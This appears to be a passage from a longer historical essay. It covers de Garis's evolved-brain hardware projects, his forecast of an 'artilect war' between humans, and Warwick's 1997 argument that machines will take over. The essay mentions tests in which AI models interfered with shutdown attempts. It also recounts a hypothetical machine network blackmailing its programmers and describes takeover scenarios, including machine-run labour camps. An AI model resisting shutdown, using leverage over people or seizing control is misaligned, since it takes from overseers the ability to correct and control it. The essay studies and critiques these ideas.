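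The modules also had a limited capacity. When de Garis and Korkin had one follow a random curve, its output matched the curve fairly well for a while and then stopped matching it. They concluded that any long behaviour would need several modules running in turn, each producing part of it. A module also could not learn once it had evolved. De Garis and colleagues proposed changing this with pulses that keep circulating in a module as a trace of what has happened to it, but they described this as future work.

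Two papers from 2001 reported running these tests on the machine itself instead of in software. *Initial evolvability experiments on the CAM-brain machines (CBMs)* (De Garis, Buller and colleagues, 2001) called it essential that individual modules evolve well enough before anyone builds a brain from them. The companion paper, *Early experiments on the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (De Garis, De Penning and colleagues, 2001), set the same condition. The group was still testing individual modules in the year the billion-neuron brain was due.

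### The robot kitten

The brain was to control Robokoneko, Japanese for "robot child cat". The design called for a robot 25 centimetres long, with 23 motors, a camera, microphones and a radio link to the CBM, which was much too big for it to carry. People without technical training would be able to see whether the robot worked. De Garis and colleagues said they chose a kitten to attract the media and so help the project get money after 2001.

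Nobody seems to have built it. Sean McLennan, a student who surveyed the project for Douglas Hofstadter's course "AI Hope and Hype", found that it had no physical form in March 1999. McLennan (1999) explains in *Building Artificial Brains* that the group did not want to spend tens of thousands of dollars on a body before knowing whether it could evolve the movements.

The group evolved the robot kitten's movements in simulation because a physical robot cannot try out 60,000 ways of walking in a few seconds. The detailed simulation was still too slow, so the group substituted a rough model made of blocks and set the first chromosomes by hand to approximately the right values. This produced the movements "walk", "veer left", "bow", "arch back", "stretch" and "breast stroke". The group planned to refine them on the detailed model and then on the robot.

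A virtual cat eventually walked, jumped and pranced across Korkin's laptop. The short article *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself* credits its movements to the CBM's neural network, which the 2001 *Guinness Book of World Records* listed as the world's most complex artificial brain. But Korkin told the reporter that the chromosome in this case was the sequence of motor actions. This fits the plan that he and de Garis had published, which was to evolve movements in ordinary simulation software and then use them as targets for the modules. If so, the cat's movements came from that software rather than from an artificial brain, which would still have to reproduce them.

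In early 2001, de Garis and Korkin still expected the kitten to be running around the laboratory in about two years.

### Why good modules do not add up to a brain

Even if every module had worked perfectly, engineers would still have faced the hardest part, which was deciding what each module should do. To evolve a module, an engineer must specify its exact output for each input, and the profile *Hugo de Garis* names this as the machine's main limitation. The right output is easy to specify for a timer, but much less clear for a module somewhere between the kitten's eye and its legs at the moment the kitten loses interest in a ball. Specifying the right signal for every such module would require already knowing how the brain works, and de Garis readily admitted that nobody did.

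De Garis proposed a team of "brain architects" to decide what modules the brain needed and how to connect them. McLennan noticed that this conflicted with the group's reason for using evolution. The group held that a circuit of 1,000 neurons was too complex for people to design, yet it expected people to design an arrangement of 32,000 such circuits. McLennan also thought it odd that nobody seemed to have considered evolving the arrangement too.

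There was good reason to hesitate, because a full brain has 64,640 chromosomes, or 5.9 billion digits, and a trial of the whole kitten yields only one score. No one could tell from a low score which of the 64,640 modules was at fault, and a random change to one of them would usually make no visible difference. Time alone would not rule out this approach, since 60,000 trials would fit into a week if each took ten seconds.

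Small errors could also build up. De Garis and colleagues expected signals to pass through 20 or more modules in a row. If each module gave the right output 95.7 percent of the time, and one mistake spoiled everything after it, a chain of 20 would be right with probability $0.957^{20}$, or about 42 percent. Real modules might tolerate some errors in their inputs, as the memory unit tolerated a missing pulse. They might equally do worse, because each would have evolved on clean inputs but would receive imperfect ones from other modules.

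Designing the modules also required a lot of human labour. De Garis and Korkin allowed an engineer half an hour to think up each module and its scoring rule, and estimated that 16 people would need two years for 64,000 modules. At half an hour per module, a billion neurons would take more than 200 working years, and a human-sized brain would take about 22,000. The machine had made evolution so fast that thinking up the modules had become the bottleneck, as de Garis and his colleagues had foreseen.

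### How CAM-Brain ended

De Garis never got as far as testing these difficulties. By the time the ATR laboratory closed, he had been at Starlab for a year, and Starlab had bought a CBM for half a million dollars. He later posted an account of what followed, giving only his side of a bitter quarrel, and Broderick (2002) forwarded it to a mailing list in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*.

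The machine arrived in the summer of 2000, when Starlab was in an old building with poor air-conditioning, and switching it on often cut the power to the whole building. De Garis thought the power cuts convinced Starlab's chief executive that the machine was a dud. It worked well once Starlab had moved to a larger building, but by then the chief executive had stopped paying attention, and he had not paid the whole bill. De Garis's "hardware colleague" switched the machine off over the internet. De Garis had $100,000 of his own money in Starlab and did not want to press its chief executive. He left for his summer conferences in 2001 expecting a loan to settle the matter, but Starlab went bankrupt.

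De Garis had seen the machine run "for about a month". He recalled that it did evolve modules in a few seconds, which he found "breath taking". Genobyte had built four machines, and de Garis supposed that the ones in Japan and Europe were sitting unused. It would have been hard to build more to the same design because Xilinx had stopped making the chip they used.

The last CAM-Brain paper, *The CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (De Garis and Korkin, 2002), appeared in January 2002. Its abstract still stated that Starlab would start building the first artificial brain in 2001, although Starlab had been bankrupt for half a year. Money problems and a quarrel stopped the project before the approach could be properly tested, so the record does not prove that it was hopeless. But after eight years, the project had produced no working brain of even a dozen modules to suggest that the approach was promising.

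### The China-Brain project

De Garis tried again in China with the China-Brain Project, which began in 2008 on a grant of 3 million yuan. He planned a brain of about 15,000 modules. Six months later, the budget had grown to 10.5 million yuan and the plan now called for between 10,000 and 50,000 modules, according to *The China-Brain Project*, an October 2008 progress report by de Garis, Zhou and colleagues. About 20 people worked on the project at Xiamen University, in teams for vision, language and consciousness. The consciousness team had not yet decided what it would do.

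The team replaced the cellular automaton with a more ordinary neural network that could take in a small colour photograph. Each photograph had 60 × 60 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gave 10,800 inputs. The team evolved a detector for one person's face using three photographs of that person and three each of two other people. The detector then recognised the same person in new photographs. A shoe detector rejected faces about 95 percent of the time. These are decent results from so few examples, but faces are easy for a shoe detector to reject. In a real room, it would also have to distinguish shoes from objects such as handbags and slippers.

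This time the team used a robot that anyone could buy, a waist-high walking machine called NAO, from the French company Aldebaran. It came with software for controlling its movements, and the team decided to use that rather than evolve control for the robot's 25 motors. The evolved networks would mainly recognise things, while conventional programs moved the limbs. Robokoneko's designers had intended evolved modules to move the robot as well.

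People would still connect the modules by hand. De Garis and his colleagues planned to build the first "micro-brain", of about a dozen modules, once the connecting software existed. They hoped to have tens of thousands of modules by the end of 2011. De Garis retired about a year before that deadline, and there seems to be no record that the project completed a brain on that scale.

### How capable AI came about instead

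The neural networks that became powerful after 2012 were trained with backpropagation, a method that already existed when CAM-Brain began. At each training step, backpropagation calculates whether slightly raising each weight in the network would increase or reduce the error. A genetic algorithm uses only one score per network and finds improvements by trial and error. The information backpropagation provides about each weight makes it practical to train networks with hundreds of billions of weights.

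It also largely avoids the problem of assembly. Developers train a language model as a single network to predict the next piece of a text, then train it further on people's judgements and on tasks with answers a computer can check. They specify the desired output, and training determines what each part of the network contributes. De Garis was right that engineers would build useful networks without understanding how they work, but he expected evolution to produce them one small module at a time.

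De Garis also put great weight on the number of neurons. In 2025 engineers at Zhejiang University unveiled Darwin Monkey, a computer with more than 2 billion artificial neurons, according to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025). That is twice the number he promised for 2001, and the neurons communicate by pulses, as those in the CBM did. The strongest AI systems of 2026 do not run on machines of this kind.

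## The artilect war: a forecast of war between people over building superior machines

De Garis did not think his forecast depended on his own success. "Even if I fail to build an artificial brain, others will succeed," he wrote in the 2001 draft of *The Artilect War*.

The artilect war is fought between two groups of people, before any advanced artilect exists. They fight over the risk that artilects would exterminate humanity. De Garis used a separate name, "species dominance war", for a war between people and artilects. He gave people no chance of winning that war, so his Terrans attack other people, the only enemies they can beat.

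### From one paragraph to a full scenario

In 1989 de Garis gave the war about a paragraph. He expected a bitter conflict on "a planetary and military scale", but he gave no death toll and did not say how the fighting would start. He still hoped that exiling the Cosmists to space might prevent it.

By 1997, when *Wired* magazine interviewed him, de Garis had added the Cosmists' flight into space to his forecast of the war. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Finney (1997) summarised the interview for a mailing list. The Cosmists would seek refuge in space to build their artilects, the Terrans would pursue them, and the Cosmists would need offensive weapons as quickly as possible. Finney compared this with the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that intelligent machines in space would leave the earth alone for some time while their skills matured.

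The 2001 draft has the fullest version, which de Garis offered as a speculative example. People buy robots that clean, teach and keep them company, and every few years they replace them with cleverer ones. Owners begin to ask how clever the robots will get. Then something goes wrong, perhaps when a household robot poisons its owners' drinks or a network of machines blackmails its programmers for more hardware. Governments agree to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence, but slowly, because the world economy runs on such machines and a country such as Japan would be at a disadvantage if it stopped while Korea or China carried on. If people can build artilects in a basement, even democracies have to spy on their citizens to enforce the ban.

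In de Garis's scenario, several hundred Cosmists, some perhaps vetted with truth drugs, secretly set up a colony in the asteroid belt and pass it off as a mining company or a religious order. They work on artilects and weapons, such as a plague of microscopic machines that destroys human brains. When the Terrans find out, each side threatens to annihilate the other. De Garis compared this to the nuclear balance of terror between the United States and the Soviet Union, but he expected the standoff to end in war. If the Terrans win, a later generation of Cosmists tries again, and the cycle repeats "until eventually the Cosmists win".

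In de Garis's 2008 conference paper, the war starts on earth. Terrans assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and burn down robot factories. Then they seize the world government that he expected to exist by mid-century and begin killing Cosmists in a global purge. The Cosmists, who have anticipated this, strike back. This version leaves out the asteroid colony. De Garis had written in the draft that the details of how the war breaks out "don't matter too much", but they do matter for judging how likely it is. A colony of a few hundred fugitives and a coup against a world government are different scenarios, and neither makes the other more probable.

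De Garis placed the war in the second half of the twenty-first century. He used the term "climbing time" for the years between the first signs of intelligence in machines and a sharp rise in that intelligence. If the climb took less than about five years, people would have no time to form camps and arm themselves, so there would be no artilect war, although artilects might still turn on everybody. He did not expect the climb to begin before 2030. He thought it would last at least ten years, and probably much longer, because engineers would have to figure out the human brain piece by piece.

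### What the three camps want

The Cosmists' case starts from the size of the universe. A person lives about 80 years in a cosmos billions of years old, and de Garis thought that only something immortal and far more intelligent could explore much of it. He imagined an alien who visits the earth three billion years ago and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into multicellular life. There would be no plants, no people and no Beethoven's Ninth. He admitted that the rise of larger creatures was "no picnic" for the bacteria, but argued that if preventing it would have been a tragedy, so would banning artilects, whose equivalent of the Ninth is beyond human imagination.

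The story is effective because its readers are on the winning side. They are also the only ones who can have an opinion about it, since bacteria can't. De Garis's more fanatical Cosmists hold that one artilect is worth a trillion trillion human beings. He thought a hand-held artilect would be faster than a brain by about the same factor, so they seem to measure worth by processing speed. He offered no reason why anyone should measure it that way.

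De Garis gave the Cosmists three other arguments: people are curious by nature and will not stop; the robot industry will grow too large for anyone to shut down; and the American and Chinese armed forces will each fear the other's soldier robots. These are good reasons to expect that somebody will build artilects, but they don't show that anybody should.

The Terrans' main argument is that nobody can predict how an artilect will treat people, so the only way to avoid all risk is not to build one. For de Garis, this unpredictability followed from his older argument about machines that modify themselves. He compared the Terrans to a householder who shoots a burglar to stop him from killing the family. He also had them object that a Cosmist who builds an artilect risks the lives of billions of people who never agreed to it. This is perhaps their best point, because it holds even if the risk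 is small. De Garis expected much of the Terrans' support to come from fear of anything alien, rather than from these arguments.

People in the third camp, called "Cyborgists" in Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*, want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Some of them hope this will prevent the war, since there would be nothing to fight about if everyone became an artilect. De Garis thought this naive because it would work only if everyone converted at the same rate. In Vice's interview *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he imagined adding a grain of sand, rebuilt atom by atom as a computer, to a newborn's brain. The baby would become an artilect and no longer be human. In the 2001 draft, the grain was sugar, and the mother had in effect killed her child. Terrans would hate Cyborgists as much as they hated artilects, and would grow more paranoid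 because they could not tell a Cyborgist from an ordinary person at a distance.

De Garis's point about different rates is strong. But the baby story jumps from no implant to one with a trillion times the brain's capacity, and people would more probably adopt such devices in small steps. He granted that early implants might contribute about as much as the brain they joined. He called this scenario "harder to judge" than the others, and his forecast of a two-sided war fits it least well.

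### De Garis's own side

For about ten years de Garis presented both cases without choosing a side. His friends told him it was hypocritical to expect humanity to choose when he would not, so he chose the Cosmists. In the draft he wrote "So publicly I'm Terran" and "Privately I'm Cosmist", meaning that he warned people about artificial brains while still trying to build them. He admitted he had picked the names of the two camps to favour his own. When an audience member told him he deserved to be killed if he persisted, de Garis replied that he had met one of the first Terrans.

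The profile *Hugo de Garis* describes him as a "seething, bubbling mass of contradictions" for this reason. His defence was that machines of human intelligence were decades away and that earlier ones would do a lot of dull and dangerous work, so it was too soon to stop but a good time to start arguing. He also asked himself whether he would continue if he knew for certain that billions would die, and his answer is harder to defend. He wrote that his "cold Cosmist side" would push ahead while the rest of him found the idea repulsive, and that he supposed he would have to live with the dilemma.

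De Garis called Cosmism a "scientist's religion", and at least one scholar of religion has taken that description seriously. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci compared the work of de Garis and several other writers on robotics with Jewish and early Christian apocalypses. Those texts describe a world split between good and evil, a catastrophe that ends it, and a perfect world afterwards in which the faithful have new and better bodies. *The Artilect War* has the two irreconcilable camps, the final battle and the gods, but it doesn't promise salvation. Believers in an apocalypse know which side will win and expect to be on it, whereas de Garis's Cosmists may well be killed by the gods they build. Geraci's comparison may help explain why de Garis divided humanity so readily into two camps. It can't settle whether real people would go to war over artilects, because a forecast that resembles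 a religious story can still come true.

### How much faster than a brain?

De Garis calculated how far artilects would surpass people by counting how many bits each could process. For the brain he multiplied the number of neurons by the connections per neuron and allowed 10 bits a second for each connection:

$$10^{11} \times 10^{4} \times 10 = 10^{16} \text{ bits a second}$$

For the artilect he used Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. He extended the trend until one atom stored each bit, which he expected by about 2020. An object the size of an apple contains roughly $10^{24}$ atoms. If each can switch in a femtosecond, or $10^{-15}$ seconds, the whole device processes

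$$10^{24} \times 10^{15} = 10^{39} \text{ bits a second}$$

In 2008 he rounded this up to $10^{40}$, which made a hand-held artilect $10^{24}$ times as fast as a brain. He estimated that an asteroid-sized artilect would run at $10^{52}$ bits a second, $10^{36}$ times as fast as a brain.

De Garis knew that heat would be a problem. Ordinary logic gates destroy information. An AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, and if the output is 0, nobody can tell which of three possible inputs produced it. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in the 1960s that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat, about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. At $10^{40}$ erasures a second, a device that fits in a hand would release $3 \times 10^{19}$ watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that falls on the whole earth. De Garis therefore relied on reversible computing. A reversible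 gate has as many outputs as inputs, so the machine can copy its answer, run the calculation backwards and erase almost nothing. This works in theory, but nobody has built a reversible computer anywhere near this scale.

No such device existed by the end of 2020. Researchers at IBM stored a bit on a single atom in 2017, but they needed a scanning tunnelling microscope and a temperature close to absolute zero. The largest storage drives that fit in a hand now hold roughly $10^{15}$ bits, about a billionth of de Garis's figure. Closing that gap would take 30 doublings, or another 60 years at one doubling every two years.

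Part of the error is that Moore's law describes components on the flat surface of a chip. At one component per atom, a square centimetre would hold about $10^{15}$ of them, so reaching $10^{24}$ would require stacking about a billion such layers. No trend in 2001 pointed to stacking on that scale. De Garis assumed that reversible computing would make solid blocks of circuitry possible.

A more serious problem, which de Garis had already granted, is that speed alone does not produce intelligence. He wrote that by 2008 the top supercomputers were close to $10^{16}$ bits a second and still far from intelligent. He expected neuroscience to supply what was missing. But $10^{24}$ is only a ratio of speeds, and extra speed often helps less than one might expect. Suppose a machine solves a problem by trying every combination of yes-or-no choices. Each extra choice doubles the work, so a machine $10^{24}$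 times as fast can handle only about 80 more choices in the same time.

The forecast of war remains fairly plausible despite all this, because people could fear a machine only ten times as capable as themselves, and the AI systems of 2026 reached their current abilities on ordinary chips.

### Gigadeath

"Gigadeath" is de Garis's word for a death toll in the billions, which he considered typical of any major war late in the twenty-first century. He got this figure by extending a curve of death tolls from past wars. The graph in his 2008 paper shows 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic wars, 20 million for the First World War, 50 to 100 million for the Second, and "billions" for the artilect war.

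He gave no formula, but it is easy to reconstruct one. Take 75 million for the Second World War and date each war by its midpoint, 1809 for the Napoleonic wars and 1942 for the Second World War. Deaths then grew 75-fold in 133 years. If they go on growing at the same exponential rate for the 138 years from 1942 to 2080, the toll is

$$75 \text{ million} \times 75^{138/133} \approx 6.6 \text{ billion}$$

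So his arithmetic works, given his numbers, but slightly different numbers give very different results. Historians usually put the deaths in the Napoleonic wars at several million, and if the curve starts from 5 million, it reaches only about 1.25 billion. If it runs through the two world wars alone, it reaches more than 80 billion, about ten times as many people as are now alive. De Garis also left out the Taiping war, a civil war in China from 1850 to 1864 that killed at least 20 million people by the usual estimates. A curve from the Taiping war to the Second World War reaches about 640 million, which falls short of gigadeath.

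Three wars are too few to establish a trend, and de Garis picked them. He was also careless about how many people were killed for political reasons in the twentieth century. He put the number at about 200 million in his February 2001 essay and had raised it to 300 million by 2008 without saying why.

There has also been no war on the scale of the Second World War since 1945. On the reconstructed curve, a major war in 2026 would kill more than a billion people. A full nuclear war might do that, so the curve is perhaps not absurd as an estimate of what weapons can do, but that is clear without a graph. Nuclear weapons are also widely thought to be one reason the states that own them have avoided fighting each other.

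### Would the Terrans really strike first?

De Garis expects war, rather than just a very bitter argument, because the Terrans must attack before artilects exist. They have a fair chance of defeating the Cosmists, who are only human, but would have no chance against artilects, so they cannot wait to see whether the artilects turn out to be friendly. The Cosmists expect this and arm themselves in advance, which gives the Terrans another reason to attack soon.

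This is a recognisable cause of war. States have attacked rivals because they expected to be weaker later, and a rising power struggles to convince rivals that it will not use its future strength against them. An artilect would be an extreme case, because no promise its builders made could bind it.

But an attack has to be better than the alternatives, and de Garis did not check whether it was. Let $h$ be the chance that artilects, once built, kill everybody. Suppose that the Cosmists will certainly build them unless the Terrans attack, that an attack succeeds with probability $w$, and that the war kills a share $c$ of humanity. If the Terrans do nothing, the expected loss is $h$. If they attack, it is

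$$c + (1 - c)(1 - w)h$$

because the war kills some people for certain and, if the attack fails, the artilects may still kill the rest. De Garis gave the Terrans at least a 50-50 chance of winning, so take $w = 0.5$. If the war kills 2 billion people out of 8 billion, then $c = 0.25$, and the attack saves lives on average only if $h$ is above 40 percent. Yet de Garis wrote in the draft that the chance of extermination "may be remote". If it is 10 percent, the attack is worth making only if the war kills fewer than about 420 million people, and that would not be gigadeath.

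His Terrans could get around this in two ways. They may expect to win by killing a few million Cosmists rather than billions of people, as de Garis had them planning. That plan makes sense only if the Cosmists are unprepared, but he insisted that they would be ready and that both sides would know each other's arguments. Or the Terrans may count the loss of all future generations, which would make extinction far worse than the death of everyone now alive. Such a Terran might attack even at a very small $h$. This is probably the fairest reading of de Garis, whose Terrans talk constantly about the survival of the species. They would still have to worry that a war with late twenty-first-century weapons might itself end the species.

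A ban would suit the Terrans much better than a war if they could verify that everyone complied. De Garis thought they could not, because he expected that a few hundred people on an asteroid, or one person in a basement, would eventually be able to build an artilect. So far, though, companies have trained the most capable AI systems in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, since they need rare chips and as much electricity as a city. If better methods made training cheap, de Garis's objection would apply again.

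Delay should appeal to the Cosmists too. By de Garis's own account, their whole case rests on the view that human affairs are tiny beside the billions of years ahead. On that scale, it hardly matters whether the first artilect appears in 2080 or 2280. A Cosmist who believes this ought to prefer a two-century moratorium to a war that he has an even chance of losing. He could not accept a permanent ban, and the Terrans might not trust him to accept a temporary one, but there is a lot of room for compromise. A Cosmist who wants to see an artilect before he dies still has a motive to fight, but it is a personal motive that does not follow from the Cosmist case.

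In the draft, de Garis listed eight scenarios that avoid a catastrophe and found each of them implausible. In one, the Terrans wipe out the Cosmists quickly and with little harm to everyone else. In others, the Cosmists escape into deep space and die there, or their artilects leave the solar system, kill each other, or fall victim to even greater artilects from elsewhere. None of the eight is a negotiated settlement. The omission is strange because he so often compared the artilect dispute with the struggle between capitalism and communism, in which the two main powers built enough weapons to destroy each other but signed treaties to limit them and never fought each other directly.

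Some early readers thought that the forecast might itself do harm. Moss (2000), in *Re: Hugo de Garis*, quotes Anders Sandberg, another contributor to the same mailing list, who thought that de Garis was possibly worsening the problem by setting up the conflict in advance in a "very cartoonish manner". Sandberg credited him with at least trying to think ahead, but Moss thought even that was too generous. Sandberg's worry has some basis in de Garis's own logic, because each side in his story arms itself in response to what it expects the other to do. A scientist who tells each side that the other will come to exterminate it adds to those expectations. But de Garis had few followers who might have acted on them. Yudkowsky, on the same list that June, doubted that de Garis was even serious about preventing the war, a charge that Yudkowsky (2000) also made against the computer scientist Bill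 Joy.

### The audience votes

De Garis's one piece of evidence about what people wanted came from votes he held at the end of his talks. He asked the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they would decide to wipe humanity out. He had expected about 10 percent to say yes, but the votes split about 50/50, and sometimes 60/40 one way or the other. This depressed him, because he thought an even split would make the conflict more bitter.

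The votes are weak evidence even about opinion. People who go to a lecture on godlike machines are unusual, and these people had just listened to a persuasive Cosmist. De Garis gave no count of audiences or voters. Raising a hand also commits no one to anything. De Garis did not believe the result himself, and wrote in the draft that most people would side with the Terrans out of fear when they actually had to choose.

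The audience votes are even weaker evidence of a coming war. De Garis noticed that most people in his audiences, like him, felt strongly both for and against building artilects, so the division was mainly within individuals rather than between them. People who are each half in favour of artilects will split about evenly if they have to vote, but that doesn't make them two sides ready to fight, and they would probably welcome a compromise.

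### The forecast against the record up to 2026

De Garis expected intellectuals to be debating artilects vigorously by 2010. He expected the general public to join in once people had machines at home that could hold a conversation, which in 2001 he imagined was about ten years away. Such machines took about twice as long to arrive, and they run in data centres instead of household robots, but the public debate did follow. He was also right that rivalry between the United States and China would make work on AI hard to stop. Since 2022 the American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly for military reasons.

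Public opinion looks more Terran than de Garis's audiences did. AP-NORC (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64 percent of American adults held that view and only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data. These questions differ from de Garis's, and a person who wants AI to slow down may still want it eventually. But the polls sampled the public broadly and do not show an even split. Nor do they show a country dividing into hostile camps, since majorities of both main parties told AP-NORC that development was too fast. The clearer division may be between regions, though de Garis thought geography would probably not matter much. Ipsos (2026), in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found people in Asia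 and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

The best-known Terran document so far is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. De Garis's Terrans would demand more than this conditional delay, which he did not include in his list.

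In November 2026 the leaders of the AI industry argued publicly about something close to de Garis's central question, "Who or what should be dominant species". Axios (2026), in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both argued for keeping people in charge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek, and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes.

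De Garis deserves some credit, because few people in 2001 expected the heads of large companies to be arguing about this within 25 years. But the argument does not fit his two camps. All three companies are trying to build extremely capable machines, which ought to make their leaders Cosmists, yet all three leaders say in public that people should stay in control. De Garis left no room for that position because he defined artilects as uncontrollable, so building one meant giving up control. The people who now build the most capable machines mostly treat these as separate decisions. They may be wrong, in which case his warning about artilects will look more accurate than his forecast of who would fight whom.

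De Garis dated the war to the second half of this century, so it is too early to say that it will not happen. His own reasoning may rule it out sooner, because it implies that the Terrans and Cosmists would have no time to fight if the climb in machine intelligence led to a sudden take-off within five years. If that climb began with the chatbots that reached the public in late 2022, a take-off before the end of 2027 would meet this condition.

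## March of the Machines: Warwick's 1997 case that robots will take over

In *March of the Machines*, Kevin Warwick argued that people would hand power to machines a little at a time, for sensible reasons, until they could no longer take it back. He foresaw no war between Cosmists and Terrans. The book came out in London on 6 March 1997 with the subtitle "Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World". A slightly revised edition followed in 1998 as *In the Mind of the Machine*. In 2004 the University of Illinois Press reprinted the book under its first title, with the new subtitle "The Breakthrough in Artificial Intelligence".

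### How clever machines come to rule

Warwick (1997) gave a short version of the argument in *Come in humans, your time is up*, which appeared the day after the book. Many animals are stronger or faster than people, so he concluded that people rule the earth because they are the most intelligent species on it. He argued that a machine could overtake people without thinking as they do or being conscious. The skull limits the size of a brain, but engineers can keep adding to a machine or a network. Machines already calculated faster than people and remembered more, and they could use senses that people lack, such as ultrasound. Warwick saw no reason why machine intelligence should stop at the human level.

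He then explained why people would put such machines in control. Businesses automate because it is profitable, and a computer that trades shares works too fast for anyone to check each decision. Andrew (1999), in *In the Mind of the Machine*, a review of the 1998 edition, noted that Warwick also used "robot" for networks of this kind, and that the greatest threat might come from them. Military rivalry is another reason. Warwick imagined a defence system that answers an attack with missiles or pilotless aircraft, without waiting for a human order. If intelligent, it might fire first, especially if the enemy had a similar system. The side with the cleverer machine would win, so neither side could risk holding its machines back.

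Warwick gave two reasons why people could not just switch the machines off. The first was that people depend on them. A country that switched off its defences in a war would be helpless, and he thought the internet was already too big and too useful for anyone to turn off. The second was that some machines that modify themselves would evolve towards a "will to survive", and these would be the hardest to switch off. In tests, researchers have since seen some AI models interfere with attempts to shut them down, which is better evidence for this second argument than anything Warwick had.

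Warwick concluded that a takeover was all but inevitable and that humanity would soon be "merely an insignificant historical dot". His argument requires fewer assumptions than de Garis's. It relies only on ordinary progress and competition, and doesn't need an intelligence explosion or a machine that loses its moral code through random experiments.

But one of Warwick's own examples weakens his argument. He asked what would happen if a superhuman were born with 1,000 times normal brain power, and answered that people could drop it into the Thames one night and sleep soundly. He meant that no biological rival could threaten humanity. If he was right, even an enormous advantage in intelligence is not enough to take control. The superhuman loses because it is alone in a world that other people control. Warwick's machines are dangerous mainly because people have already connected them to banks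 and weapons.

### The year 2050

The second chapter describes a world under machine rule, and Jim Fehlinger copied a long extract from it to a mailing list in 1999. In this world, by 2050, machines keep people as labourers for rough ground and awkwardly shaped spaces. They castrate the labourers and trim their brains to remove anger, depression and abstract thought. Labourers start work at age 12, work almost 16 hours a day, sleep in barely heated camps, and go to the incinerator, worn out, at 27 or 28. A few wild humans live mostly underground to escape the poison gas that machines spread over whole regions. According to Andrew, a later chapter says machines might also hunt people for sport.

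Finney objected on the same mailing list that people had run all the real camps of this kind, and that nothing suggests machines would be worse. He thought casting machines as the villains was close to racism. Warwick had given his reason at a British Association meeting in September 1995. People are not "nice and generous" to less intelligent animals, he said, so they can't rely on intelligent robots being nice to them (Connor, 1995, *Machines 'could take over planet'*). That is a fair reason to be unsure how machines would behave, but not a reason to expect labour camps in particular.

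The camps don't make much economic sense either. People farm animals for meat, milk and skins, none of which a machine needs. Machines able to conquer the world could presumably also build robots that climb, instead of raising humans for 12 years to do it. If they had no use for people, they might well treat them as people treat most wild species, taking their land and paying them little attention. People might be no better off that way than in the camps.

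### The treaty Warwick wanted

According to the publisher's description of *March of the Machines* (Warwick, 1997), Warwick saw an urgent need for an "anti-proliferation treaty". This is hard to reconcile with his view that a takeover was all but inevitable. Presumably he meant inevitable unless governments acted together, but by his own account military rivalry would make such cooperation very hard.

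Others later attempted part of what he asked for. In 2010 the British roboticist Noel Sharkey and other specialists met in Berlin to discuss how to control armed robots. The Register (2010) quoted Sharkey as saying that they disagreed on some issues but agreed that states must act to prevent indiscriminate use. In 2021 about 50 countries met at the United Nations in Geneva to work on a treaty, according to The Conversation's *Lethal autonomous weapons and World War III*. The talks had not produced one by the end of 2025. Such a treaty would also cover only weapons, not the trading networks that worried Warwick too. He still put the military first in 2019, when he told Abram that the public knew little about what armed forces were doing with AI.

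### The Seven Dwarfs

As evidence for his forecast, Warwick pointed to a group of small robots at Reading called the Seven Dwarfs. Each was about six inches high, ran on three wheels and weighed about 600 grams. Warwick, Kelly and colleagues (1995), in *Behaviour and learning in completely autonomous mobile robots*, emphasised that no cable connected the robots to a power supply or computer, and that nobody steered them by radio. The robots measured distances with ultrasound, and some could find a charging station when their batteries ran low.

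Iain Goodhew, a doctoral student in the group, explained the two "instincts" the robots started with to Goldbaum, in *Robot Teachers*: it is good to go forward, and it is good to move away from objects. The robots had to learn which movements achieved this. For the experiments in which robots shared what they learned, the group used "fuzzy automata", a simpler method than a neural network. An automaton of this type is a short list of possible moves for one situation, such as "wall near on the left", with a probability for each move. In a standard version, when a move $i$ turns out well, the program raises its probability $p_i$ to

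$$p_i + a(1 - p_i)$$

where $a$ is a small number that sets the speed of learning, and shrinks the other probabilities so that they still add up to 1. With five moves that start at 0.2 each and $a = 0.1$, a single success raises a move to 0.28, and ten in a row raise it to about 0.72. "Fuzzy" means that a wall can count as partly near and partly far, so that one trial adjusts the lists for both situations.

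Ian Kelly and David Keating, who did much of this work, then linked two robots by radio so that one could learn from the other's experiences as well as its own. They described the set-up in *Shared experience learning on a pair of autonomous mobile robots* (Kelly and Keating, 1996). Kelly, Keating and Warwick (1997) reported in *Mutual learning by autonomous mobile robots* that the receiving robot learned faster and more robustly than one without this help. This result is the best supported of those from the robots, but it is modest and unsurprising, since the receiving robot had more trials to learn from in the same time.

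The public demonstration took place on Friday 15 November 1996, between Reading and the State University of New York at Buffalo. Keating had the idea of using the internet. A robot called Bashful ran in Reading and another called Happy in Buffalo. Each exchanged radio signals with a nearby computer, and the internet connected the two computers. Happy stood still while it received what Bashful had learned. When it started moving, it was erratic at first, then crossed the floor smoothly without touching the cardboard wall around it. Later it began to hit the wall, perhaps because the floor was slippery or its wheels were dusty, and moments later it slowed down. The robots also took turns as teacher. Switching a robot off erased everything it had learned from the other.

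Warwick told Reuters that this was "a major breakthrough for machinekind" and the first time one robot had programmed another. One robot had programmed the other only in a narrow sense, by passing on adjustments within a learning program that the researchers had written. The researchers had also chosen the two instincts and arranged the exchange. Three years later, in Salon's *Professor cyborg*, Warwick called it "a fairly simple demonstration that robots do learn and adapt" and laughed about its place in the *Guinness Book of Records*.

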